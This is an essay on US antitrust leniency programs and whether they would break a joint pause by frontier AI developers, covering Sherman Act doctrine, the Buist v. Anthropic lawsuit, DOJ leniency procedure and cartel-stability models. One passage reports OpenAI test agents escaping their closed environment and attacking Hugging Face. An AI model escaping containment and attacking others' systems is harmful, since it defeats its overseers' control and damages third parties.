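# Antitrust leniency programs and the stability of a joint AI pause

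## Why a joint AI pause raises the question of leniency

An antitrust leniency program is a competition authority's standing offer to members of cartels, which are agreements among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output. Members usually hide a cartel, so the authority rewards the first one that reports it and cooperates with the investigation. That member escapes criminal prosecution in the United States, or fines in most other countries with such a program. Members that report later do not get the same deal. The offer's effect depends on how much the members trust one another, because a firm that would otherwise stay silent for years may report if it suspects that a partner is about to.

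AI developers have recently been discussing a joint pause, in which rivals would agree to stop or slow the training or release of their most capable models so that safety research could catch up. Their aim would be to prevent accidents and loss of control, not to raise prices. But they would be limiting output together, which formally comes close to the definition of a cartel. If American law treated the pause as one, the first developer to report it might escape prosecution while its rivals faced it. This raises the question of whether leniency programs, which governments designed to break up cartels, would also break up a safety pause.

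### What a joint pause would restrain

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested several restraints, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Developers could limit the computing power used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, or the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. They could also agree on checkpoints, where a model with a dangerous ability, such as breaking into software on its own, would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Rivals ordinarily compete on all of these things.

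The argument for a joint pause is that a lone pause achieves little. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company would change little except who is in front, and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime. Amanda Askell and her co-authors had earlier described this as a collective action problem, in which all developers would do better by cooperating but each believes it would do better by defecting. Felstead's example is a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

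Developers do sometimes pause alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked another company's systems, and that autumn a spokesman said it had again paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Both pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own systems, so they are weak evidence that a developer would hold back for long because of a general danger while its rivals carried on.

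### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, all of which are agreements. A developer that decides on its own to slow down therefore does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes that others will follow. A court can infer an agreement from circumstances, but since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to plead facts that suggest one, and parallel decisions that each firm might have made alone are not enough.

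Courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. For most agreements they apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A few kinds of agreement are per se illegal, meaning that a court condemns them by category and does not ask about justification or actual effect. Price fixing is the best-known member of the group, and agreements among competitors to limit output normally belong to it too. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn output limits this way because they are so likely to harm competition. (The Court then applied the rule of reason in that very case, since a sports league has nothing to sell unless its teams agree on some things. The NCAA lost anyway.)

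A formal agreement to pause therefore risks per se treatment, in Felstead's view, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification could rescue an agreement whose sole purpose was to restrict production. The rule of reason would not make a pause legally safe either, because it weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition, and a lower chance of catastrophe is not obviously a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead does allow that a court might look more kindly on an AI pause with monitoring and fixed triggers, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely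 on people who never bought anything from the developers.

A pause will hold only if the members commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defection. Felstead points out that these same features prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but members could also ignore it more easily.

Section 1 can be enforced criminally or civilly. Only the Justice Department can prosecute under it, through its Antitrust Division, which also runs the American leniency program. Section 1 sets a maximum fine of $100 million for a corporation, and a maximum of $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. A separate federal statute lets a court raise those fines to as much as twice what the offenders gained or their victims lost. By long practice, the Division brings criminal charges only for per se offenses and seeks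 civil court orders to stop other violations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Division, has only civil powers. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs recover treble damages, or three times their proven loss.

Leniency in the United States is a promise not to prosecute criminally. It matters a great deal to an executive who might go to prison and very little to a company that expects only civil suits, so how strongly it tempts members of a pause to apply depends on whether they believe prosecutors would treat the pause as a crime.

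### Leaving a pause and reporting it

A developer leaves a pause when it openly or secretly resumes the training or release it had agreed to hold back. It reports a pause when it tells a competition authority about the agreement. Leaving and reporting have different causes, though they are easy to confuse because both betray the other members.

A developer that thinks it can take the lead, or suspects that a rival is already cheating, has reason to leave the pause and resume training whether or not a leniency program exists. Leniency gives a developer a motive to report the agreement, namely the fear of prosecution and the fear that a partner with the same worry will report first. A developer could have these fears while still believing in the pause. It could also have them after leaving, because a company that walks out of an unlawful agreement remains liable for the time it took part.

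Leaving a pause and reporting it also have different effects. If one developer leaves, the others can continue without it, though the race makes that unattractive. A report gives prosecutors a witness against all the other members, whose lawyers would probably tell them to leave the pause at once. A report could therefore end a pause that would have survived a single departure. The collapse of a pause would not by itself be evidence against leniency, since the race could also have caused it. Such evidence would require a pause that had survived the race and collapsed because a member wanted to be the first to report to the Justice Department. Felstead's account of the legal dangers covers lawsuits but not leniency, so this comparison is an inference from how the rules work.

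### The pacing proposals of 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. In a passage that Felstead quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. These conditions were demanding because several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, check that the others had stopped, and agree beforehand on what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would judge.

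The next month, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the incident in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight summarizes the essay's plan in three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, and governments would eventually extend the arrangement to the rest of the world. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. Amodei thought coordination among companies would need government help. He asked officials to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,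 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who controls the developer SpaceXAI, backed the call the same day. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Some companies evidently wanted legal cover. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

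### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They ask for treble damages and an injunction.

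The plaintiffs are challenging a private arrangement among AI companies. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object when the companies ask Congress or an agency for regulation. They trace the arrangement to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and that his rivals accepted it the same day. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

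Stan found only executives' statements and press reports in the complaint, and no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. This evidence falls some way short of proving an agreement. When an executive says that the industry should slow down and a rival applauds, both have endorsed a policy, but to win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies committed themselves to one another. A court would also want to know what they had committed to, perhaps a ceiling on computing power or a delayed release. Lehane's remark is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it describes contact between competitors, but several weeks of joint work on safety could have consisted of sharing information about vulnerabilities. The request for a waiver is weaker evidence than the plaintiffs suggest, because a company that had not yet agreed to anything would also ask for one if it wanted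 to know whether it was allowed to.

An insider could fill these gaps, and leniency programs exist to encourage insiders to come forward. So far the court's reported rulings have concerned procedure. SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration and to separate itself from the other defendants. The judge refused the separation, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026).

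The developers also face a suit with the opposite aim. In November a group of nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to bar five AI companies from further developing their most advanced models. If the nonprofits won, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because companies that obey a binding legal command are not conspiring. Felstead applies this reasoning to legislation, and it would also cover a court order.

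### What the antitrust officials have said

Four current and former officials responded to the pacing proposals in September, and an analysis on the legal site Mondaq collects their remarks. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting their position. His predecessor, Lina Khan, answered that AI companies have no exemption from existing law. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, argued that the companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Division, also thought the existing framework was sufficient and promised a meeting to any laboratory with a concern.

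These remarks do not amount to permission for a pause. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which covers technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not agreements about output or release dates. The Mondaq analysis considers a coordinated slowdown much closer to an antitrust violation. Woodward's remarks matter most for leniency, because only Woodward was speaking for the officials who decide whether to treat a pause as a crime. Khan and Kanter are out of office, and Ferguson's agency cannot prosecute anyone.

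Formal guidance could settle some of this. Before the summer, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and in September the department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing law was enough. The department has set up a task force on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Woodward is co-chair, and the Antitrust Division is a member. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its tasks include guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI, and it can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges in such cases.

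The Division has lacked a permanent head since February 2026. Woodward took over direct oversight that summer without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub, general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, on 21 July, and a Senate committee advanced him on a party-line vote in September. His nomination was still pending on 11 November, when the law firm Steptoe published *What Does The Blue Wave Mean For Antitrust Enforcement?* (2026). A developer that wanted to report a pause that month would not have known who would next lead the Division or how the Division would view safety agreements.

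## How the US leniency program works

The Department of Justice's Antitrust Division has a leniency policy with unusually firm rules. A company that meets all the conditions in *7-3.000*, the antitrust chapter of the public handbook for federal prosecutors (the Justice Manual), will face no criminal charges for the cartel it reported. The policy covers criminal conspiracies under the Sherman Act. According to the program's home page, *Leniency Policy*, the Division designed it for price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation, so the procedure is easiest to follow in an ordinary price-fixing case.

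### From first suspicion to final letter

Suppose a lawyer at a manufacturing company finds messages in which a sales manager and a competitor discuss next year's prices. The lawyer cannot yet tell whether the two reached an agreement, how long it lasted or which other companies joined. Finding out could take months, and meanwhile another member might report the cartel. The Division grants leniency to only one company per conspiracy. In *A Matter of Trust*, a speech from early 2020, Richard Powers, then the Division's deputy head for criminal enforcement, said that some companies had come second by days or even hours.

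A marker lets the company claim its place before it has finished investigating. Its lawyer emails the Division or leaves a voicemail, names the client, and describes in general terms what the company has found. The lawyer must also identify the industry, product or service precisely enough for the Division to check whether anyone has already reported the same conspiracy. If the place is free and the company qualifies, the Division grants the marker, and no other member of the conspiracy can get one while the company holds it.

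A company needs little evidence to get a marker. Powers urged companies to ask for one "at the first hint of cartel activity". He said evidence of contact with competitors was enough, even if the lawyer did not know whether it had led to an agreement, whether the agreement was per se illegal or whether it had affected the American market. If the evidence later showed no crime, the company could withdraw the marker or let it expire. The Justice Manual's wording is now slightly stricter and requires some evidence "indicating that the applicant has engaged in a criminal antitrust violation", but the company still does not have to admit anything at this stage. A company that doubts whether its agreement was a crime can therefore hold first place while its lawyers work out the answer, and members of a joint pause might well be in that position.

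The company then investigates itself. It often has about a month at first, though the Division can extend the deadline. Lawyers collect documents from every country where the company has them, interview employees, and give prosecutors detailed summaries of what those employees know. Powers acknowledged that this stage took longer than it had 20 years earlier. Prosecutors used to accept lawyers' summaries and a few damning documents, but by 2020 they almost always wanted to interview several witnesses themselves. Once the company has supplied enough to move to the next stage, it has "perfected" its marker.

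The company must also confess, in what is "truly a corporate act". If two sales managers admit that they fixed prices while the company denies any part in it, the company has not confessed. The Division also looks at how hard the company tries to get its employees to cooperate. If one employee is reluctant, the Division can still grant the company leniency and exclude that person.

At this point the company gets a conditional leniency letter, the Division's first grant of leniency. The company then has to show that it meets the conditions and keep cooperating for as long as the Division pursues the other members. Powers said he expected "motivated and engaged cooperation" from the grant of the marker to the last prosecution in the conspiracy. The Division sends the final letter after it verifies what the company told it, normally once the investigation and any prosecutions are over. An applicant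 may therefore rely for years on a promise that the Division can still revoke.

Powers used the Division's packaged seafood investigation to show what happens to companies that do not receive leniency. Bumble Bee Foods and StarKist both pleaded guilty. Bumble Bee paid a $25 million fine, which the Division had reduced because the company could not afford more, and StarKist paid $100 million, the statutory maximum. The Division also charged four of their executives. Three pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the fourth, Bumble Bee's former chief executive. Leniency would have spared either company the conviction and the fine, and protected its employees from prosecution.

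A company that comes second can still earn a smaller fine, with the reduction depending on how early it comes forward and how useful its cooperation is. Since 2019, a company with an effective compliance program may also qualify for a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors eventually drop the charges if the company keeps to certain terms. Some defense lawyers worried that this would weaken the incentive to report first, because companies might keep quiet and bargain later. Powers replied that requests for markers had held steady, though he was speaking only months after the change. His stronger argument was that a deferred prosecution agreement, unlike leniency, does not give the company's employees immunity or reduce its civil damages.

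### The conditions for Type A and Type B leniency

The Manual divides corporate leniency into two types. A company gets Type A leniency if it reports before the Division has begun an investigation or heard about the conduct from anyone else. Type B is for a company that cannot meet those criteria but reports before the Division has a strong case against it.

| Condition | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
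| What the Division knows | It has not begun an investigation and has no information about the conduct from any other source | It may already be investigating, but does not yet have evidence likely to produce a lasting conviction of the applicant |
| Prompt reporting | The applicant reports promptly after discovering the conduct | Same |
| Confession | The applicant confesses candidly and completely, as a company | Same |
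| Cooperation | Timely, truthful, continuing and complete | Same, and it must advance the investigation |
| Repair | The applicant makes best efforts to pay restitution to injured parties, remedy the harm and improve its compliance program | Same |
| Role in the cartel | The applicant did not coerce anyone to take part and clearly was not the leader or originator | Same |
| Place and fairness | No further condition | The applicant is the first to qualify, and leniency for it would not be unfair to others |

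The main difference between the two types is how predictable the result is for the applicant. A Type A applicant that meets the conditions gets leniency. For a Type B applicant, the Division decides in its "sole discretion" whether the existing evidence would be enough to convict the applicant, and then judges whether leniency would be fair. In judging fairness, prosecutors consider the nature of the conduct, the applicant's role in it, its criminal history and how early it came forward. Type A also protects current directors, officers and employees who cooperate, while under Type B their protection is discretionary.

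Whether a company reported promptly depends on when it "discovered" its own conduct. Under the Division's published answers to frequently asked questions, last revised in January 2023, that is when the board or the company's lawyers first learned of the conduct. The sales manager in the example knew about the price fixing from the start, and if his knowledge counted as the company's, hardly any company could report promptly. A lawyer may take some time for a preliminary inquiry, but there is no fixed number of days, and the applicant has to prove that it was prompt.

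The applicant must make restitution to its victims. It needs a realistic plan for paying them before it can get the conditional letter, and it has to pay them before it can get the final one. Companies usually do this by settling private lawsuits or paying court-awarded damages.

A company that threatened to ruin a smaller rival unless it joined the cartel cannot get leniency, however many other companies were involved. The Manual also bars an applicant that "clearly" was "the leader or originator" of the cartel. The Division has long taken the singular wording to mean a single organizer or ringleader. If two companies planned a cartel together, both remain eligible, and so do all the members of a cartel that had no obvious leader. The rule keeps a company from creating a cartel, recruiting its rivals and then escaping punishment by reporting them. A broader exclusion would have deprived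 the Division of many of its best witnesses, because the companies that organized a cartel usually know the most about it.

### Whether an applicant has to stop

The current conditions do not expressly require an applicant to end its participation. The 1993 policy required a company to take "prompt and effective action to terminate its part in the activity" (Department of Justice, *Key Aspects of Revised U.S. Antitrust Division Corporate Leniency Program*). Powers and Goldman (2023) explain in *Remediation Compliance and Restitution Under the New Leniency Policy* that the Antitrust Division replaced that duty in 2022 with the duty to report promptly.

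A company would still be reckless to keep fixing prices on its own initiative after reporting. It must make best efforts to remedy the harm and to reduce the risk of further offenses, and it could hardly claim to be doing either while the price-fixing continued. Its confession also wouldn't cover offenses committed after the report.

The Division may, however, want the company to look as if it is still taking part. Under the old policy, a company could continue to participate with the Division's approval if this helped the investigation. Powers said in 2020 that early cooperation could let prosecutors use covert techniques while there was still conduct to observe, and that employees covered by the company's leniency might have to help. The Division's methods include wiretaps, undercover agents and conversations recorded with one participant's consent. Prosecutors might therefore ask the sales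 manager to record the cartel's next meeting. They have reason to ask early, before the other members suspect anything and destroy evidence. A company can thus report a cartel and keep attending its meetings, so the other members cannot take its attendance as proof that it has not reported them.

### Stolt-Nielsen and the duty to stop

By the time Powers spoke, the Division had revoked only one conditional grant of leniency, in a case about the old duty to stop. Stolt-Nielsen, which ships chemicals in tankers, approached the Division in late 2002 about a cartel in that trade and signed a conditional agreement in January 2003. Its cooperation helped the Division win guilty pleas from two competitors. Prosecutors then concluded that one of Stolt-Nielsen's executives had kept colluding for months after the company's own lawyers discovered the cartel. That would mean the company had not promptly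 ended its part in the cartel, so the Division revoked the agreement in 2004.

Stolt-Nielsen asked a federal court to stop the Division from indicting it and won, but an appeals court reversed that decision in *Stolt-Nielsen v. United States* (2006). The court held that judges could not block an indictment in advance, though the company could use the agreement as a defense after being charged. The Division indicted Stolt-Nielsen later that year. In 2007 a trial judge heard the evidence, found that the company had not broken the agreement, and dismissed the charges.

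Stolt-Nielsen escaped conviction, but only after an indictment and more than three years of litigation. The effect on other companies is hard to measure, because a company that decides not to report has good reason to keep that secret. In November 2008, a year after the dismissal, the Division published *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* and model letters so that companies could see the terms before they applied. In 2020, Powers still called trust "a prerequisite for leniency to work", and he cited the absence of any other revocation as a reason to trust the Division. That record is reassuring, though he was defending his own program. The appeals court's ruling is less reassuring for applicants, because it means a company can enforce the Division's promise in court only after the Division has publicly accused it of a crime.

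### The revisions of 1993 and 2022

The Division had offered leniency since 1978, but the early program gave a company little reason to risk confessing. Prosecutors could refuse leniency even to a company that met the conditions, and no company could get it once an investigation had begun. The 1993 revision made leniency automatic for a company that qualified before an investigation, and it created a second route for those that came later. It also automatically protected cooperating directors, officers and employees of companies in the first group. A company's lawyers could now tell its board with some confidence what would happen if it confessed. Powers considered such predictability essential to the program, along with severe penalties and a real fear of detection.

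Under the 1993 policy, a company that discovered a cartel had to stop taking part promptly but, until 3 April 2022, did not have to report it immediately, as JD Supra explains. It could therefore end its part quietly, keep the evidence, and apply for leniency only if an investigation seemed likely. Jonathan Kanter, who then headed the Division, said that a company behaving this way "does not deserve leniency". In the Department of Justice's press release on the change, *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*, he warned boards and executives that they would face consequences for "sitting on their hands" after discovering an antitrust crime.

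The 2022 revision made prompt reporting a condition of leniency and required companies to remedy the harm and improve their compliance programs. Companies previously had to pay restitution "where possible", but now had to use their best efforts to pay it. The Division also added nearly 50 questions and answers to its public guidance. According to Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, it moved the policy into the Justice Manual to make it easier to find and to show that the changes would last.

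The requirement to report promptly probably speeds up the race to confess for most companies, because a lawyer who finds suspicious messages can no longer advise the board to stop the conduct and wait. But a company that has already waited too long may stay silent, because it may no longer qualify for leniency and a confession would then expose it to prosecution. The burden of proof adds to the incentive to stay silent, since a company that cannot show when its lawyers first learned of the conduct cannot be sure it would qualify.

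The Division has since made smaller changes. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025), the text then in force dated from March 2024. The Manual now also covers companies that discover a cartel at a business they are buying. The buyer can benefit from a presumption against prosecution if it reports before the deal closes, meets the leniency conditions and agrees to let the Division delay the deal.

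In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide policy on corporate self-reporting. The policy replaced nearly all the separate policies of the department's divisions and local offices but does not apply to antitrust crimes, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the Antitrust Division as the only exception.

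The exception matters a great deal to a company that reports second. Under the department-wide policy, a company does not have to be first. Prosecutors will decline to charge it if it discloses its crime voluntarily, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as a history of offenses. A company that narrowly fails to qualify can normally expect an agreement not to prosecute and a fine at least 50 percent below the bottom of the guideline range. If the same rules covered cartels, several members could confess and all escape charges, so they would have much less reason to hurry. Under the Justice Manual, however, a company that reports its own antitrust crime but does not meet the leniency conditions cannot get a decision not to prosecute.

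The Division does not appear to have changed its leniency policy in 2026. In March it said that its new whistleblower rewards would not displace leniency (Koenig, 2026, *New Whistleblower Program Adds 'Bit More Stick,' DOJ Says*). In July, PYMNTS's *Race to Report* (2026) still described conspirators as racing for immunity.

### What leniency leaves exposed

A leniency letter protects a company from prosecution for the antitrust crime it reported. If the same employees also committed fraud, other prosecutors could, at least in theory, charge the company for that, according to PYMNTS's *The Department's Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policy Changes*. The government could also sue under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its loss from a company that defrauded it. In 2019 the American Bar Association's antitrust section asked the Justice Department to limit those recoveries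 to actual losses when a leniency recipient had cooperated, which suggests that antitrust lawyers saw the exposure as a serious deterrent. The FTC and state attorneys general can still bring civil cases. Foreign competition authorities run their own programs, and Powers acknowledged that the cost of cooperating with several at once might discourage companies from applying.

For many cartel members, the largest remaining risk is a private lawsuit, and confessing to prosecutors gives the plaintiffs much of their case. Congress reduced this problem in 2004 with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA), and made the relevant provisions permanent in 2020. A leniency recipient that cooperates satisfactorily with the plaintiffs pays only single damages, and only for harm connected with its own sales.

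Suppose a cartel overcharged its customers by $100 million, including $20 million on the applicant's own sales. Ordinarily a court would treble the loss to $300 million and hold every member jointly liable, so the plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of them. The applicant could not make the others repay their shares, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives defendants no such right. The applicant could therefore owe as much as $300 million, whereas under ACPERA it would owe $20 million. The other members would still be jointly liable for the remaining $280 million, since courts normally treble the loss before subtracting what one defendant has paid.

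Most cartel lawsuits settle, so few applicants would have paid the full $300 million. But the threat of paying that much affects what a company will pay to settle, and ACPERA removes the threat for one cartel member while leaving it in place for the others. An executive deciding whether to report therefore has to consider both what the company would save by reporting first and what it would face if a rival did.

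To get the reduction, the applicant has to give the plaintiffs a full account of what it knows, hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available. The judge in the civil case decides whether it has done enough, so neither the company nor the Division can guarantee the result. In 2013 a federal court in California refused the reduction to a leniency recipient in a case about replacement car lights because the company had not cooperated adequately with the plaintiffs. ACPERA reduces damages only for companies with a leniency agreement. If the Division regards the conduct as a civil matter and will not grant leniency, the company remains liable for treble damages however fully it cooperates with the plaintiffs.

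## The case that leniency would break a pause

Economists have worked out in some detail how leniency programs destabilize cartels. They were studying price fixing, so applying their models to an AI pause is an inference. It also depends on the Antitrust Division treating a joint pause as a crime, which is far from certain. If it did, the models give several reasons to expect that leniency would make a pause harder to keep, and perhaps harder to agree on.

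### Why the members would have to enforce a pause themselves

Cartel members cannot sue one another for breaking their agreement, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, the economist Spagnolo traces the power of leniency to this weakness. Every member can gain by cheating, for instance by secretly undercutting the agreed price, so the others have to watch it and threaten to retaliate, usually with a price war. The threat works only if they all expect to deal with one another for a long time. All this contact leaves each member with evidence against the others, so a cartel always has witnesses, whereas a person who commits a crime alone can try to avoid them.

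A criminal pause would have the same problem. No court would enforce a developer's promise to its rivals not to start a training run, so the members would have to police one another, which, as Felstead warned, creates evidence of the agreement.

Spagnolo distinguishes two conditions that a cartel has to meet. Each member must expect to gain more from joining than from competing (the participation constraint), and more from staying than from cheating (the incentive constraint). An authority can stop a cartel by making either condition fail. Making joining unprofitable requires the threat of penalties that outweigh everything the members expect to gain, but cheating may already be almost as profitable as staying, so a smaller incentive can be enough to make members cheat. Spagnolo argues that leniency can therefore deter cartels with much lower expected penalties than ordinary enforcement needs.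 For AI developers, this implies that leniency could end a pause that they all still preferred to a race.

### How leniency could tip the choice

In a simple example, two identical developers have agreed to pause. Each values the pause at 10 a year, counting both its profits and the danger it believes the pause avoids. If one secretly resumes training, it gets 14 that year because its rival is still waiting. The rival then finds out, the pause collapses, and both race from then on, which each values at 6 a year. Each values a gain next year at 0.8 of the same gain now, a ratio economists call the discount factor. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

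An endless race is worth 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30, or 24 if it starts next year. With no antitrust law, staying in the pause forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 and leaving is worth 14 + 24 = 38, so neither developer has a reason to leave.

Now suppose the pause is a crime. Each year there is a 0.1 chance that prosecutors detect it, in which case each developer pays a penalty of 20 and the pause ends. The value of staying, V, is this year's value minus the expected penalty, plus the discounted value of what comes next:

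V = 10 − (0.1 × 20) + 0.8 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 30)

This gives V = 10.4 / 0.28, or about 37.1. A developer that leaves silently still risks prosecution that year, so leaving is worth 14 − 2 + 24 = 36. This is slightly less than V, so the pause survives.

A leniency program also lets the developer leave and report the agreement on the same day. With full leniency the developer pays nothing, so leaving and reporting is worth 14 + 24 = 38. That is more than staying is worth, so the pause breaks.

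| Legal setting | Stay in the pause | Leave silently | Leave and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antitrust law | 50 | 38 | No reason to report |
| Prosecution without leniency | 37.1 | 36 | 18 |
| Prosecution with full leniency | 37.1 | 36 | 38 |
| Prosecution with leniency and a reporting cost of 3 | 37.1 | 36 | 35 |

Both developers would still rather pause than race, since pausing is worth 37.1 to each of them and racing is worth 30. But the pause fails because each would do even better by being the one that ends it.

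In this example, the threat of prosecution cuts the advantage of staying in the pause over leaving it from 12 to about 1, and leniency removes the rest. Adding leniency changes the outcome only because the threat of prosecution has already made the pause fragile. If the members had more to gain from the pause, or less to gain from a year's head start, the same leniency program might not change the outcome.

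Reporting also has a cost, because a company with leniency must still compensate its customers, though ACPERA can limit the amount. If this costs the developer 3, leaving and reporting is worth only 35 and the pause holds again. Any cost above about 0.9 would be enough, a small amount compared with the penalty of 20. The case that leniency would break a pause therefore depends heavily on how much private plaintiffs could recover.

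Whether leniency breaks a pause also depends on how patient the developers are. In this example, with no antitrust law, the pause holds if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Prosecution raises that minimum to about 0.74, and full leniency to about 0.83, so two developers with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the pause even under full leniency. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms can collude a little or a lot. In that model, if firms are patient enough, leniency does not work and may even increase collusion.

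AI developers may be less patient than ordinary manufacturers. A company that expects the next two generations of models to settle who leads the industry has little reason to care about cooperation five years from now. But a company that fears a catastrophe has a lot to lose in later years, and that fear is presumably why it joined the pause.

### Three ways to weaken an agreement

In the example, leniency saves the leaver an expected penalty of 2. *Divide et Impera* (Spagnolo 2004) counts such protection from fines as one of three ways a program can destabilize a cartel without paying rewards. The protection works only if the leaver loses less by reporting than it would otherwise expect to lose in penalties.

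Leniency can also protect a member that cheats from its former partners. Cartel members may punish a cheat with a short, ruinous price war, accepting the losses because they expect collusion and its profits to return afterward. If the cheat reports the cartel and repeat offenders face heavier penalties, those future profits shrink, and the others have less reason to fight the price war. Members of a pause might likewise threaten to race at full speed for six months if anyone cheated and then offer to resume the pause. Such a race would endanger all of them, so the threat would be hard to believe once a report had made a second pause legally riskier than the first. The example omits this effect because it assumes that a collapsed pause never resumes.

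Finally, leniency makes it riskier to trust the other members. Spagnolo finds that even a moderate program always adds to this risk, and he notes in his survey that the increase is larger when only the first company to report can benefit, as in the United States.

An earlier model, in Motta and Polo's *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (2003), has an authority with a limited budget that must divide its staff between opening investigations and completing them. Firms can refuse to collude, collude and stay silent, or collude and confess as soon as an investigation starts. With leniency, more of them confess, which saves the authority time and lets it open more cases. But leniency also lowers the fines that colluding firms expect, so some cartels form that full fines would have prevented.

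The second effect can be large. With the two developers' values, Motta and Polo's formula implies that an agreement whose members always confess can survive with full leniency if the yearly chance of an investigation is below 60 percent. If the members had to pay the full fine of 20, the chance would have to be below 10 percent. This result helps a pause less than it seems to, because their basic model assumes that every member that confesses gets the lower fine and that the cartel starts again after a year. In the United States, only one company gets leniency, and companies convicted over a pause would be unlikely to resume it the next year on the same terms.

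Motta and Polo also conclude that leniency has no effect if firms can get it only before an investigation begins. They assume that the authority cannot convict a firm that has left the cartel, so a firm that leaves has no need for leniency. Spagnolo considers this assumption unrealistic. When he dropped it in later versions of his own model, firms again had an incentive to leave the cartel and report it at the same time. He is right about American law, under which leaving a cartel does not erase past liability. But Motta and Polo are probably right that an investigation makes confession much more attractive, and the American program also offers leniency after an investigation has begun, known as Type B leniency.

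### What happens when the risk of prosecution rises

If the chance of detection never changed, it would be hard to explain why any cartel uses a leniency program. A firm that expected to report would not have joined, and a firm that had no reason to report in the first year would still have none years later. Yet many companies have formed cartels and reported them years later. Harrington (2008), in *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs*, explains this with a model in which the risk varies. An investigation may start in any period, and the strength of the case varies at random. The firms see how strong the case is, then decide whether to keep colluding and whether to apply for leniency.

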